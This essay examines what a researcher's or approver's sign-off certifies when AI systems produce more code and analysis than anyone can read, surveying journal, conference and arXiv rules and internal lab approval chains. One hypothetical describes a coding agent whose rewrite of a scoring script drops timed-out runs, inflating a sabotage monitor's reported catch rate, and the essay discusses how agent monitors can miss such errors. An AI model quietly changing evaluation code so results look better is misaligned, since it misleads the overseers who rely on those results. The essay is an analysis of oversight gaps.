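# What a researcher's sign-off certifies when AI output exceeds what anyone can read

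## What a signature on research is taken to say

In research, a sign-off is any recorded act by which a named person vouches for a piece of work or approves it. Authors sign off when they declare to a journal that they stand behind a manuscript, engineers when they approve a colleague's code change, and managers when they put their names under a safety report. The attestation is what the signer claims about the work by signing. Other people rely on it when they cite the paper or run the code without redoing the work. AI systems now produce more research than any signer can read, and it has become unclear what a signer can truthfully claim.

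Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, illustrates the size of the gap. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective. It then runs many AI agents (language models that carry out tasks step by step) for up to 12 hours, some analyzing data and others searching the literature, and produces three or four scientific reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 full-length papers.

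Suppose a careful checker gets through 200 lines of code an hour and needs half an hour for each paper. The code then takes 210 hours and the papers take 750, so a full check takes 960 hours, or 24 working weeks. Both rates are assumptions, and the total depends mostly on the one for papers. At 15 minutes a paper, the total falls to 585 hours, which is still more than 14 weeks.

Mitchener and colleagues did a similar calculation to estimate how long a person would need to do the work of a run. They assumed 15 minutes for a paper and two hours for a notebook of data analysis, and arrived at about 4.1 months. The academic groups that tried the system guessed 6.14 months. At the developers' figure of 174 working hours a month, the 960 hours of checking come to 5.5 months, between the two estimates. Checking everything would therefore take roughly as long as doing everything by hand, which would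 leave little reason to run Kosmos.

In practice, a scientist would start with the reports, which are short. A typical run produces three or four discovery narratives with about 25 claims each, and every claim links to the code or paper behind it. The scientist could feasibly follow every link, but the check would be incomplete. Each narrative draws on eight or nine agent trajectories (the record of one agent working on one task), so four narratives rest on about 36 of some 200 trajectories. The scientist would leave more than four fifths of the run unopened, including the analyses that led nowhere. Those analyses matter because a striking correlation is weaker evidence if it was the only one found in many tries.

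### Credit and responsibility

If work of this kind is to appear in a journal, somebody has to sign it as an author. Authorship joins credit to responsibility. A name on a paper helps its owner to jobs and grants, and the same name tells readers who must explain the paper if it turns out to be wrong. Many medical journals take their rules on the matter from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* has four criteria, and an author should meet all of them:

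1. a substantial part in conceiving or designing the work, or in acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the work, or "reviewing it critically for important intellectual content";
3. final approval of the version that the journal will publish;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means seeing to it that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part get an investigation and an answer.

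Only the criterion about drafting and reviewing clearly requires reading. A person who collected the samples has contributed even if they never opened the manuscript. Final approval assumes that the author has read the text, but the journal receives only the author's statement of approval. Accountability concerns what happens afterward, and a person can promise to have errors investigated without having looked for any.

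The criteria are also about the manuscript. None of them requires every author to examine the code, laboratory notebooks or raw data behind it. The closest is a passage that ICMJE (2026) added in January, under which all authors should have "the ability to review the data" that support the results. An author can have that ability without ever using it. The committee goes further when academics work with partners outside academia, saying that at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data.

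On a literal reading of the four criteria, a scientist who gave Kosmos a dataset, framed the objective, and turned the reports into a manuscript could sign as an author without reading any of the 42,000 lines. The committee probably did not intend that, but it acknowledges that the criteria were never meant to make each author check everything. Authors rely on confidence in their colleagues for the parts they have not checked. ICMJE expects them to know which co-authors are responsible for which other parts, and to have confidence in the integrity of those contributions. In large groups, it expects authors to have "full confidence" in one another's accuracy and integrity.

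### Contributors and guarantors

The problem with listing authors by name alone was already familiar in the 1990s. Papers had more and more authors, each more specialized, and readers couldn't tell who had done what. Everyone listed could take credit, but if part of the paper proved fraudulent, each could say that someone else was responsible for that part.

In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed that journals list contributors instead of authors and publish what each one did. Certain contributors would also act as guarantors of the whole work. Today, "guarantor" usually means the one author who takes responsibility for the integrity of the entire paper.

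Rennie had aired the idea a year earlier, but ICMJE was unwilling to rebuild its authorship statement around it. At a meeting in Nottingham in July 1996, the committee said only that journals may require authors to specify their contributions. One worry at the time was that a catch-all list of contributors would obscure responsibility even further. That worry is reasonable if the list stands alone, because it divides up the work without making anyone responsible for how the pieces fit together. The guarantor's role is to take that responsibility. Today ICMJE strongly encourages editors to adopt a contributorship policy, but concedes that such policies don't settle how much of a contribution makes someone an author.

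The proposal separates doing a piece of work from answering for it. A guarantor vouches for parts that other people did, and in a large project will not have repeated them. The contributor model does not address how a guarantor can do this in good conscience, a question philosophers had taken up a decade earlier.

### Trusting what one cannot check

Researchers were signing for work they hadn't read long before AI. Some of this has been plain abuse. In *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, Miller and Freiman describe ghostwriting, in which lead authors rubber-stamp other people's work, and gift authorship, in which a name goes on a paper as a favor. The honest cases are harder because nobody has done anything wrong.

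*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) uses an example from particle physics. A three-and-a-half-page paper with 99 authors reported a measurement of charmed particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups then divided up the analysis and made measurements on 300,000 events to isolate 47. The West Coast group alone put some 60 person-years into about a third of the data.

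A few of the people who knew the data best wrote a draft, the other authors revised it, and the team met to argue over the techniques of analysis. The authors therefore read the manuscript, but they could not read the work behind it. Hardwig, who had the details from a physicist on the team, concluded that many of them would not know how a given number in the paper had been produced. The case was extreme, but co-authorship was common in the field. Of 42 papers on particles and fields that *Physical Review Letters* published over three months of 1983, only five had a single author.

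Hardwig considers a case in which person A has evidence for a claim and person B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A carried out the necessary inquiry. He argues that B then has good reasons to believe the claim. These reasons are unusual because they concern A and not the claim itself. The case for the claim does not get stronger when B learns of A's evidence. A chain of such reliance, in which C relies on B and B relies on A, therefore has to end with someone who has the evidence.

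In a big experiment, the evidence is split among several people. One physicist knows one premise, a colleague knows another, and somebody else takes their word for both and combines them. Hardwig thought this could be described in two ways: either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the team knows it and no single member does. He left the choice to the reader. But he rejected the advice to check everything for oneself, arguing that a person who followed it would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

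Miller and Freiman report an objection from Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman, who hold that people who rely on experts don't have to depend so heavily on trust. They normally have indirect evidence of their own, such as agreement among several informants, an expert who seems sincere and competent, or predictions by the expert that have tended to come true. Boaz Miller replies by comparing two cases that look the same to a person relying on a colleague. The colleague has solid evidence in the first case and defective evidence in the second. The person gains knowledge only in the first, although they have the same information in both, so the difference must lie with the colleague. This seems right, and it means that a co-author can choose very carefully whom to trust and still sign something false.

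One theory of why colleagues are trustworthy treats science as a repeated game in which researchers reward reliable partners and punish unreliable ones. Hardwig objected in 1991 that sanctions for fraud are often absent or ineffective, so fear of them cannot be the explanation. Karen Frost-Arnold adds that graduate students trust others even though they are in no position to punish anyone. She argues that scientists rely on one another's moral character.

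Research collaborations have kept growing, and a 2015 physics paper listed more than 5,000 authors. Karin Knorr Cetina studied the experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and concluded that trust there attaches to "the experiment", meaning the people, equipment and process together. Ronald Giere replied that an experiment has no consciousness or intentions and so cannot be a knower. Whoever is right, a person still has to explain mistakes to the journal. Traditionally the lead author has done that, but lead authors increasingly sign for contributions outside their expertise, and Miller and Freiman consider it an open question who is accountable for group papers. Having trusted a colleague in good faith may not be much of a defense either. Ratti (2018), in *Epistemic Trust*, holds senior co-authors responsible for a colleague's misconduct precisely because they trusted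 the colleague blindly.

### When the trusted party is a machine

Much of this applies to AI. A scientist can have good reasons to believe that a system's results are mostly right, and a track record is, if anything, easier to compile for software than for people, because anyone with access can run it on problems whose answers are known. In one such test, Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos the data from a then-unpublished study of brain metabolism in cooled mice. Nine of the top 15 metabolites in its analysis matched those in the human researchers' analysis. The links from claims to code also provide a fuller record than most human collaborators leave.

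Two things carry over less well, and the first is the end of the chain of reliance. In the Stanford experiment, somebody had made each measurement and could have explained how, but no person carried out most of the work in a Kosmos run. Unless software can itself possess evidence in Hardwig's sense, which is at least contestable, the signer ultimately relies on a record that nobody has examined.

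The other is accountability. Many philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance by how people react to failure. People feel betrayed by a friend who lets them down, but only disappointed by a computer that crashes. On the common view that Miller and Freiman describe, someone who trusts a bridge really trusts the people who designed and maintain it. This view fits Kosmos less well. A bridge does what its engineers planned. The engineers at Edison Scientific can answer for how the system works in general, but they did not plan the specific claim about a gene that comes out of a customer's run, and they may never see it.

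The signer also cannot name a co-author who is responsible for the part an AI produced. According to Kaebnick, Rasmussen and colleagues, a group of journal editors, the usual argument against listing AI tools as authors is that authors must be accountable for what they write. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* assigns the responsibility that the tools cannot bear to humans. The human signer therefore takes on responsibility that a colleague would otherwise have carried, and is less able to fulfil it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) lists hallucinated facts and degraded models among the things that undermine researchers' ability to audit claims for which they remain responsible, "in theory at least".

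If Hardwig is right that sanctions do little to keep human researchers honest, then we lose less deterrence than one might think by being unable to punish a machine. The larger loss comes after an error. A journal can ask a human researcher what they did and why, and other scientists can decide not to work with that person again. A scientist can rerun Kosmos, but its output varies, so a second run on the same data may not reach the same discoveries.

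### Four things a signer may be asserting

A scientist's name on a paper from a Kosmos run could represent any of four claims. The ICMJE criteria combine several of them, and so do most readers.

The signer may be claiming to have read and understood the work. Reading it would take 960 hours if "the work" means the whole run, and perhaps a day if it means the manuscript. Understanding takes more than reading in either case. Mitchener and colleagues warn that Kosmos tends to invent unorthodox measures that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret. In a search for gene variants that protect against type 2 diabetes, it ranked candidates by a score it had devised. It added 1 to two tallies of supporting evidence, then multiplied the total by the probability that the variant is the causal one. A signer could follow every step of that calculation and still be unsure whether the score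 measures anything of interest.

A signer may instead be vouching that the process was sound: the input data were clean and properly normalized, the system performs well on this kind of problem, and an expert in the field judged the output. For this, the signer needs evidence about Kosmos and the laboratory's own routine, but need not have opened this run's code.

The signer may instead claim to have made certain checks, and say which. For example, they might honestly say they reran the analyses behind all 25 claims in one narrative and read the papers those claims cite. The signature would then not cover the other 50 to 75 claims. The developers did something similar for a finding about the timing of protein loss in Alzheimer's disease, repeating the analysis several times and then looking for the same decline in a separate, previously published dataset.

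Finally, the signer may be accepting answerability, the duty to explain the work, correct it and bear the consequences if it proves wrong. Somebody could accept this duty without opening any of the files, but they would be taking a risk, since independent scientists found only 79.4 percent of a sample of Kosmos's statements accurate. Most of the duty comes after publication, when the signer has to keep the code and data, reply to critics, and correct or retract the paper if the critics are right.

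The four meanings of a signature have different consequences when a published claim turns out to be false, for instance because of a coding error. A signer who claimed to have read and understood the whole run has to explain how they missed the error. One who vouched for the process may have said nothing untrue, because a sound process still produces some errors. One who listed checks is not at fault if this claim was not on the list. One who accepted answerability now has to answer for the error.

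## What journals, preprint servers and conferences ask authors to vouch for

Authors rarely choose among these meanings, because the journal or conference supplies the wording. Most publishers and conferences wrote their rules on AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They agree that an AI tool cannot be an author and that a person must take responsibility for whatever it produced. The rules differ, mostly in their choice of verbs, on whether that person has to do anything before signing.

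### Medical journals and publishers

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, holds authors "fully responsible" for their manuscripts, including the parts an AI tool produced, and liable for any breach of publication ethics (COPE, 2023). Authors must also disclose which tool they used and how. The statement does not require them to read the output, so an author could submit an AI-written discussion section unread and still comply, provided they disclosed how they used the tool and accepted the blame for any mistakes.

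ICMJE asks for more. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, added to its recommendations in January 2026, makes humans "ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of content made with AI. In the part for authors, ICMJE tells them they "should carefully review and edit" such content. In the part for editors, *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, it adds that authors should check accuracy and validity before submission, however they used the AI.

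These verbs ask for different things. An author who must "review" has to do the reviewing, but one who must "ensure" a result can have someone else do the work. "Responsible for reviewing" is also looser than "review", since an author can be responsible for work that others do, as a hospital manager is responsible for cleaning the wards. Only "carefully review and edit" clearly requires the author to read the text. Even that covers only the AI-generated content the author submits, which for a Kosmos paper might be a few pages of the whole run's output.

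ICMJE says authors "must" attribute quoted material but "should" review AI output. It names consequences only for nondisclosure, which may require corrective action and may count as misconduct. An author who discloses the tool without reading the output has ignored a recommendation, but ICMJE names no penalty for this.

The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, updated its guidance on AI in August 2026. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the central principle, that authors "must be responsible for the accuracy of all content". RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that authors who have to disclose AI use must state the software, version, manufacturer and dates, describe what it did, and confirm that they take full responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the output. They may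 use AI to prepare a manuscript, translate or search the literature if they verify the results, including, according to Editage's *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026), every AI-written summary of the literature.

JAMA treats references differently. Its editors had seen more and more submissions citing papers that do not exist, and they now forbid authors to generate or format references with AI. The ban suggests that they no longer thought telling authors to check more carefully would work.

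A declaration of responsibility can be quite uninformative. RheumNow's summary ends with a statement that its author used AI to research and organize the piece and "maintains responsibility for its accuracy". Readers can tell from this who is responsible for an error, but not whether anyone compared the summary with the guidance.

Publishers' policies leave similar room for interpretation. John Benjamins' *AI Policy* (2026) holds authors fully responsible and accountable for ethical conduct and asks them to declare and explain any use of AI. Many journals offer a standard sentence stating that authors reviewed and edited the output as needed and take full responsibility for it. "As needed" lets authors decide how much to review, so someone who sincerely thought the output needed nothing could sign after little review.

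### Machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The best known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. All three hold authors responsible for the whole paper, but their 2026 rules differ on what authors have to do.

NeurIPS (2026) sets the most demanding standard for the result. Authors "must ensure that all content is correct and original", which, taken literally, means an honest mistake in an appendix would break the rule. They must also "verify" that they used AI tools "in a scientifically responsible manner", which is closer to vouching for a process than to checking a text. They have to describe AI use only when it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method, so basic help with code can go unmentioned.

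NeurIPS has a different rule for its track for position papers, which argue for a view. Authors must attest that humans substantially wrote the final paper, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar changes. This specific claim comes closer to guaranteeing that somebody read the text, since it is hard to write a paper without reading it. It doesn't cover the research behind the paper, for which authors may still use AI.

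ICML requires authors to "take full responsibility for all content" and encourages but does not require them to explain notable uses of AI in their methods. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, whoever submits a paper must make sure that every co-author has "seen and approved" the final version, which is less than requiring them to have read it. ICML is much more precise about how much reviewers should read. Under its *LLM Policy*, ICML expects them to read the entire body of a paper, though not necessarily the appendices.

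ICLR requires authors to disclose any use of a language model in the paper and on the submission form, and makes them responsible for verifying and validating any research contribution the model made. Its program chairs would require a human author "for accountability" even if a model produced an entire piece of research. That author would presumably have to verify all of it, but the chairs don't explain how one person could do so.

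| Body | What authors must declare | Does it name reading or checking as an act? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPE | Which AI tool they used, and how | No | Liability for breaches of publication ethics |
| ICMJE | Whether and how they used AI, in the cover letter and the paper | Yes: "carefully review and edit" | Corrective action or a misconduct finding for nondisclosure |
| JAMA Network, as RheumNow summarizes it | Tool, version, maker, dates and use, plus full responsibility for the output | Yes: verify accuracy | RheumNow mentions none |
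| NeurIPS, main track | AI use that is an important or unusual part of the method | Not for content, which authors must "ensure" is correct | For ethics violations, up to loss of publication and notice to the authors' institutions |
| ICML | Nothing specific to AI, though it encourages an explanation | Only that co-authors have "seen and approved" the paper | Rejection without review, sometimes of all an author's papers |
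| ICLR | Any use of a language model, in the paper and on the form | Yes: "verify and validate" | Rejection without review |

In practice, these penalties mostly follow either hidden AI use or an error that somebody else finds. ICLR, for example, used detection software to flag papers that might contain a lot of AI-generated text. Because the software can be wrong, ICLR promised to act only if one of the senior researchers overseeing the reviews found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. An author who checked nothing would therefore avoid a penalty if nobody found such evidence.

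COPE's updated guidelines now recommend retraction for undisclosed AI involvement and for "serious concerns about accountability for the research", according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, has gone further and made the failure to check an offense in itself. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty in a series of posts on X in May 2026. He started from the code of conduct. As Research Information quotes him, each author who signs "takes full responsibility for all its contents, irrespective of how the contents were generated". Digital Scholarship reproduces an earlier statement in nearly the same words, under which authors take on this responsibility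 "each individually".

Dietterich wrote that if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model generated, "we can't trust anything in the paper". His examples of such evidence were references to nonexistent papers and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to revise a 200-word summary or a note telling the author to replace a table's illustrative numbers with real ones. When a submission contains such evidence, arXiv bars the authors from submitting for a year. After that, it takes their new papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them.

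The condition after the ban may hurt authors more than the ban itself, because people use arXiv to circulate work before peer review, and in Dietterich's version they would lose that indefinitely. By July the terms were milder. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can request reinstatement after the suspension. In "a number of cases", depending on the offense, arXiv will ask for peer-reviewed work first, and it typically lifts all restrictions after three peer-reviewed submissions.

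Sigurðsson also said that cases come up when a detection algorithm flags a suspect paper or a reader files a complaint about one that got through. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, told Times Higher Education that authors can appeal (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026).

The rule's formal status is a little unclear. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, points out that Dietterich announced it on X and not on a formal arXiv page, though Dietterich also described it in an interview with *Nature*. CERN Courier describes it as enforcement of standards arXiv already had. Sigurðsson did not say how many suspensions there had been, so it is hard to tell how large the threat of suspension is in practice.

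### What a fabricated reference proves

A reference to a nonexistent paper is very good evidence that nobody looked that paper up. Fortune (2026) explains that this traditionally matters because references are meant to show that authors read and engaged with the work they cite. Dietterich makes a bolder inference, that the whole paper is then untrustworthy. But if a doctoral student spends a year on a proof and asks a chatbot to complete the bibliography on the night of the deadline, an invented reference gives us very little information about the proof.

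Another argument for severity does not depend on the inference. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post about fabricated citations in accepted NeurIPS papers, objects to the claim that such citations don't necessarily affect a paper's validity. It argues that this claim signals tolerance for some hallucinated evidence and tempts researchers to hand more of their responsibility to models. I find this a more persuasive defense of the ban than Dietterich's reasoning, because it justifies a penalty even when the proof is correct.

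A clean paper is only weak evidence of a careful author. *GhostCite*, an analysis summarized by Tay, found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07 percent of 56,381 papers from leading AI and security venues. In its survey of 97 researchers, 41.5 percent said they copied reference entries without checking them. Suppose 41.5 percent of papers have unchecked references and all the bad citations are in those papers. Before seeing a paper's references, a reader would put the chance that the authors checked them at 58.5 percent, and finding no bad citations would raise it to 59.1 percent. Even if one paper in ten had a bad citation, the chance would rise only to 65 percent.

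Tay also reports a count in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 277 biomedical papers in early 2026. That is about ten times the 2023 rate, but still so low that finding no fabricated references in a paper means little.

The traces may also disappear without anyone reading more. Tay checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools that retrieve real papers before citing them. None were invented, although some had small errors such as a wrong year. Several programs now compare a reference list with publication databases and flag entries that don't match. An author can use one to remove the traces without opening any of the cited papers. This check won't show whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it.

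arXiv's moderators can therefore catch some authors who did not read their own papers, but they cannot confirm that any author did. Sigurðsson expects the detection tools themselves to date quickly, as AI improves and users react to what arXiv does.

### Scale and shared blame

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. He told Times Higher Education that the server will receive thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references every year, based on estimates by Zhao and colleagues. They counted nearly 150,000 such references across four repositories in 2025. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. Pursuing only a few cases would save effort but give authors little reason to change their habits.

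The workload is large but perhaps not impossible. If arXiv handled 3,000 cases a year at two hours each, including appeals, the work would take 6,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. The caseload and the time per case are both guesses, and arXiv also depends on volunteer moderators who are already under strain. Abalkina responds to the objection by saying that research has plenty of rules but few ways of enforcing them. She sees the ban as aimed mainly at paper mills, which sell manuscripts and authorship, rather than at legitimate authors.

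Conferences have shown that they can enforce their rules on a large scale. The organizers of ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, used software to flag suspect references in the final versions of papers accepted for 2026. Experts then confirmed by hand that the flagged references did not exist, and the organizers rejected more than 100 papers. Their authors must resubmit through the normal process. Invented references are easier to catch than falsification, plagiarism and nonsense, which worry Richardson just as much and which no database lookup can settle.

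ICML's experience with its reviewers gives less reason to rely on signed promises. Its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, because 506 reviewers connected with them had broken rules on AI use that they had explicitly agreed to follow.

arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, so a statistician who did a careful analysis could be barred from posting preprints there for a year because a colleague pasted in an unchecked introduction. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn that low-quality AI-generated content in one paper may lead ICML to reject every paper by any of its authors, whether or not they knew about it. They urge group leaders in particular to be vigilant.

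The rationale is that group leaders are well placed to supervise and now have a strong reason to do so. But the risk grows with each submission. A leader with ten submissions, each with a 1 percent chance of containing an offending passage, has nearly a 10 percent chance of losing all ten. Co-authors on the other nine papers would lose their submissions too, though they may never have seen the offending one. A leader might respond by reading everything, as the chairs hope, or by putting their name on fewer papers.

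arXiv makes two exceptions. Joint responsibility applies only to people who consented to being authors, and Sigurðsson calls adding someone without their knowledge major misconduct. If the offending paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would not suspend everyone. It would leave the collaboration to identify and punish the member who posted the paper without clearance, and might suspend that person itself. This is sensible, but it concedes that a signature on such a paper does not mean that the signer checked it. Sigurðsson did not say how large a team has to be before the exception applies.

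### Naming a specific act

Journals can require something more specific from authors than taking responsibility for a paper. In 2020, *The Lancet* retracted a study of hydroxychloroquine in Covid-19 patients after Surgisphere, the company that had supplied the hospital data, would not release the full dataset for an independent audit. The journal then began requiring more than one author to have directly accessed and verified the data.

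That requirement specifies what authors must examine, what they must do with it and the minimum number who must do it. An author who signs without opening the dataset has made a false statement, and an investigation could show it. "Verified" is still vague, since one author might recompute every table and another might only glance at the totals. Even so, the Surgisphere paper would have had difficulty meeting the access requirement alone.

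ICMJE's 2026 section on access to data is weaker because most authors need only be able to review the data. When academics work with outside partners, the academic author who accessed the primary data should also be able to take part in the analysis. ICMJE also says that editors may ask which authors had access and participated, and that research agreements with sponsors should expressly provide for access. None of this requires anyone to verify anything, so a scientist who uploads a dataset to Kosmos satisfies ICMJE by having accessed the data and being able to analyze it. *The Lancet* would also require two authors to check the data behind the reported results.

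ACL's rule on AI is unusually specific. Its organizers require authors to "manually confirm the existence and relevance of every cited source before submission". Checking a sample of the references is therefore not enough, and "manually" appears to rule out leaving the job to another AI. Confirming relevance also means opening each cited paper, at least briefly.

### How much checking, and by whom

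Authors get much less guidance on checking material outside the reference list. They can't tell from "carefully", "verify" and "ensure" whether to rerun an analysis, read the code behind it, or inspect one result in ten. Two authors could do very different amounts of work and sign the same statement in good faith. Conferences can specify an amount, as ICML does when it expects reviewers to read the whole body of a paper.

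The policies also mostly leave open whether a check by another AI counts. ICMJE makes humans responsible for reviewing, but if "responsible for" permits delegation, a person could meet that duty by running a second model and accepting its result. NeurIPS lets authors prepare a paper with any tool they like, as long as the content is correct. The ICML chairs planned to give authors access to an advanced reasoning model that would comment on their drafts before the deadline. Agarwal and colleagues present it as a source of feedback and do not discuss whether using it would satisfy any of an author's duties.

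Organizers have been clearer about their own use of software. ICLR would not punish an author based only on a detector's output, and ACL's organizers had people confirm every reference that the software flagged. By their account, they did not look up the references it passed. This is reasonable when deciding whom to punish, because a false accusation is worse than a missed fake. The same reasoning does not apply to an author, who is vouching for the references that the software passes.

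## What an approval records inside a research laboratory

Journal editors see only the finished manuscript. By then, people inside the laboratory have approved the code and experiments behind it, most of them by clicking a button, with no declaration to read or sign.

Suppose an AI company is testing a monitor, a program that watches AI agents for signs of sabotage. Over 100 test runs, the monitor catches 62 acts of sabotage, misses 18, and times out on the other 20. A researcher asks a coding agent to tidy up the scoring script, and the agent's new version drops the timed-out runs instead of counting them as misses. This raises the reported catch rate from 62 percent to 77.5 percent (62 out of 80). The example shows what each approver along the way could notice.

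### From the agent's code to the merge

The agent proposes a change by submitting a diff, which lists the lines it added and removed, and usually a short summary that it wrote itself. Automated tests then run, but they cover only what somebody thought to test, and they will all pass if the agent also rewrote them to match the new scoring.

The next check is an AI reviewer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that an automated reviewer based on the company's Claude models now reads proposed changes to the codebase before they can merge, looking for bugs, security flaws and other defects. When Anthropic tested it on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real improvement, since those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, but the tool would still have missed the other two thirds. It might catch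 the scoring error if it were given the rule that a timeout should count as a miss, but the diff may not contain that information.

A person then gives merge approval, the recorded consent that lets a code change enter a shared codebase. The approver sees the diff, the agent's summary, the test results and any comments from the AI reviewer, and decides how much of this to open. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer can tick a box marked "Viewed" beside each file, but can also approve a change with every box empty. The record includes the approver's account name, the time and the version of the code. It looks the same for a careful approval as for an unexamined approval, meaning one given without enough inspection to have found a fault. Someone tracing the error a year later could find out who approved the new scoring script, but not whether that person saw the lines about timeouts.

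These approvals now cover a lot of AI-written code. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the lines of code that Anthropic merged to production, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative, because its system for attributing lines has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day then (a made-up baseline) would now merge 800, and reading them carefully at 200 lines an hour would take four hours instead of 30 minutes.

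Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become a bottleneck, and describes its engineers as "directing and reviewing" where they used to type. It does not say how much of a change a reviewer must read. Researchers have separately measured how large volumes of code affect the quality of review.

### What "under human supervision" covers

In September 2026, Anthropic published a second set of figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* quotes the definition: Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while still under human supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share rose from less than 1 percent in February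 to 26 percent in August.

The figure is based on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" is AL4. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.

At AL4, the person still supervises but no longer directs the work closely. "Supervises" could describe an engineer who reads every change before it merges, or one who looks at a chart of the results the next morning. Neither the definition of "leads" nor the June article specifies what a human must read. Anthropic may well have internal rules about this, but an outsider who learns that Claude led a piece of work under human supervision cannot infer that anybody read the code.

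The index also estimates who does the work, not whether anyone checks it. Anthropic built it from internal work records such as Slack messages. A team that moved from AL3 to AL4 would get the same score whether it began reading the output more carefully or stopped reading it.

### From the experiment to the signed report

Once the new scoring script is in the codebase, an agent can launch the experiment. A person may have approved the overall plan, but there are far too many steps for people to approve each one. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system examines what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000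 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a human.

Anthropic designed this monitoring to catch threats. An agent that runs an experiment with a bad scoring script poses no threat, so the monitor isn't designed to stop it. A log entry showing that the action passed is evidence that the action was safe to take, but not that the experiment was any good.

The result then goes into a report. Whoever drafts it, human or AI, sees 77.5 percent in a table, perhaps with a link to the run, and writes that the monitor catches more than three quarters of sabotage attempts. Finally, a senior person approves the report. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer received a report on a model's capabilities and made the final decision on whether the company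 had shown that the model was unlikely to have reached a dangerous threshold.

An officer in that position sees the percentage and the argument built on it, but no mention of timeouts. They may also take mostly unwarranted comfort from the earlier steps: the tests passed, the AI reviewer raised no objection, an engineer approved the merge and the monitor let the experiment run. Only the AI reviewer and the engineer were shown the relevant lines, and the officer can't tell whether either considered how to count a timeout.

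Sometimes the officer can read all the evidence behind a report. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's tests of autonomy. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the conclusion therefore rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. An officer could read 16 responses in an hour and honestly claim to have examined the main evidence, but would still not know whether the 16 people had judged the model correctly.

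METR later included a much fuller account of its own limits in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this removal and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An account like this is a scope statement, a note attached to a signature in which the signer states what they checked, how they checked it, and what they did not check.

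Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. Readers can still tell from the redactions that much of the evidence for METR's main finding, that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, is hidden, but a bare approval on an internal report would give its readers no such warning.

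### A million lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the best public account of a person approving more AI-written code than they could read. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs that gets over 22 million downloads a month. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's product. Bun was written in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and their mistakes had regularly caused crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of those mistakes. In May 2026, Sumner had Claude translate the whole program into Rust.

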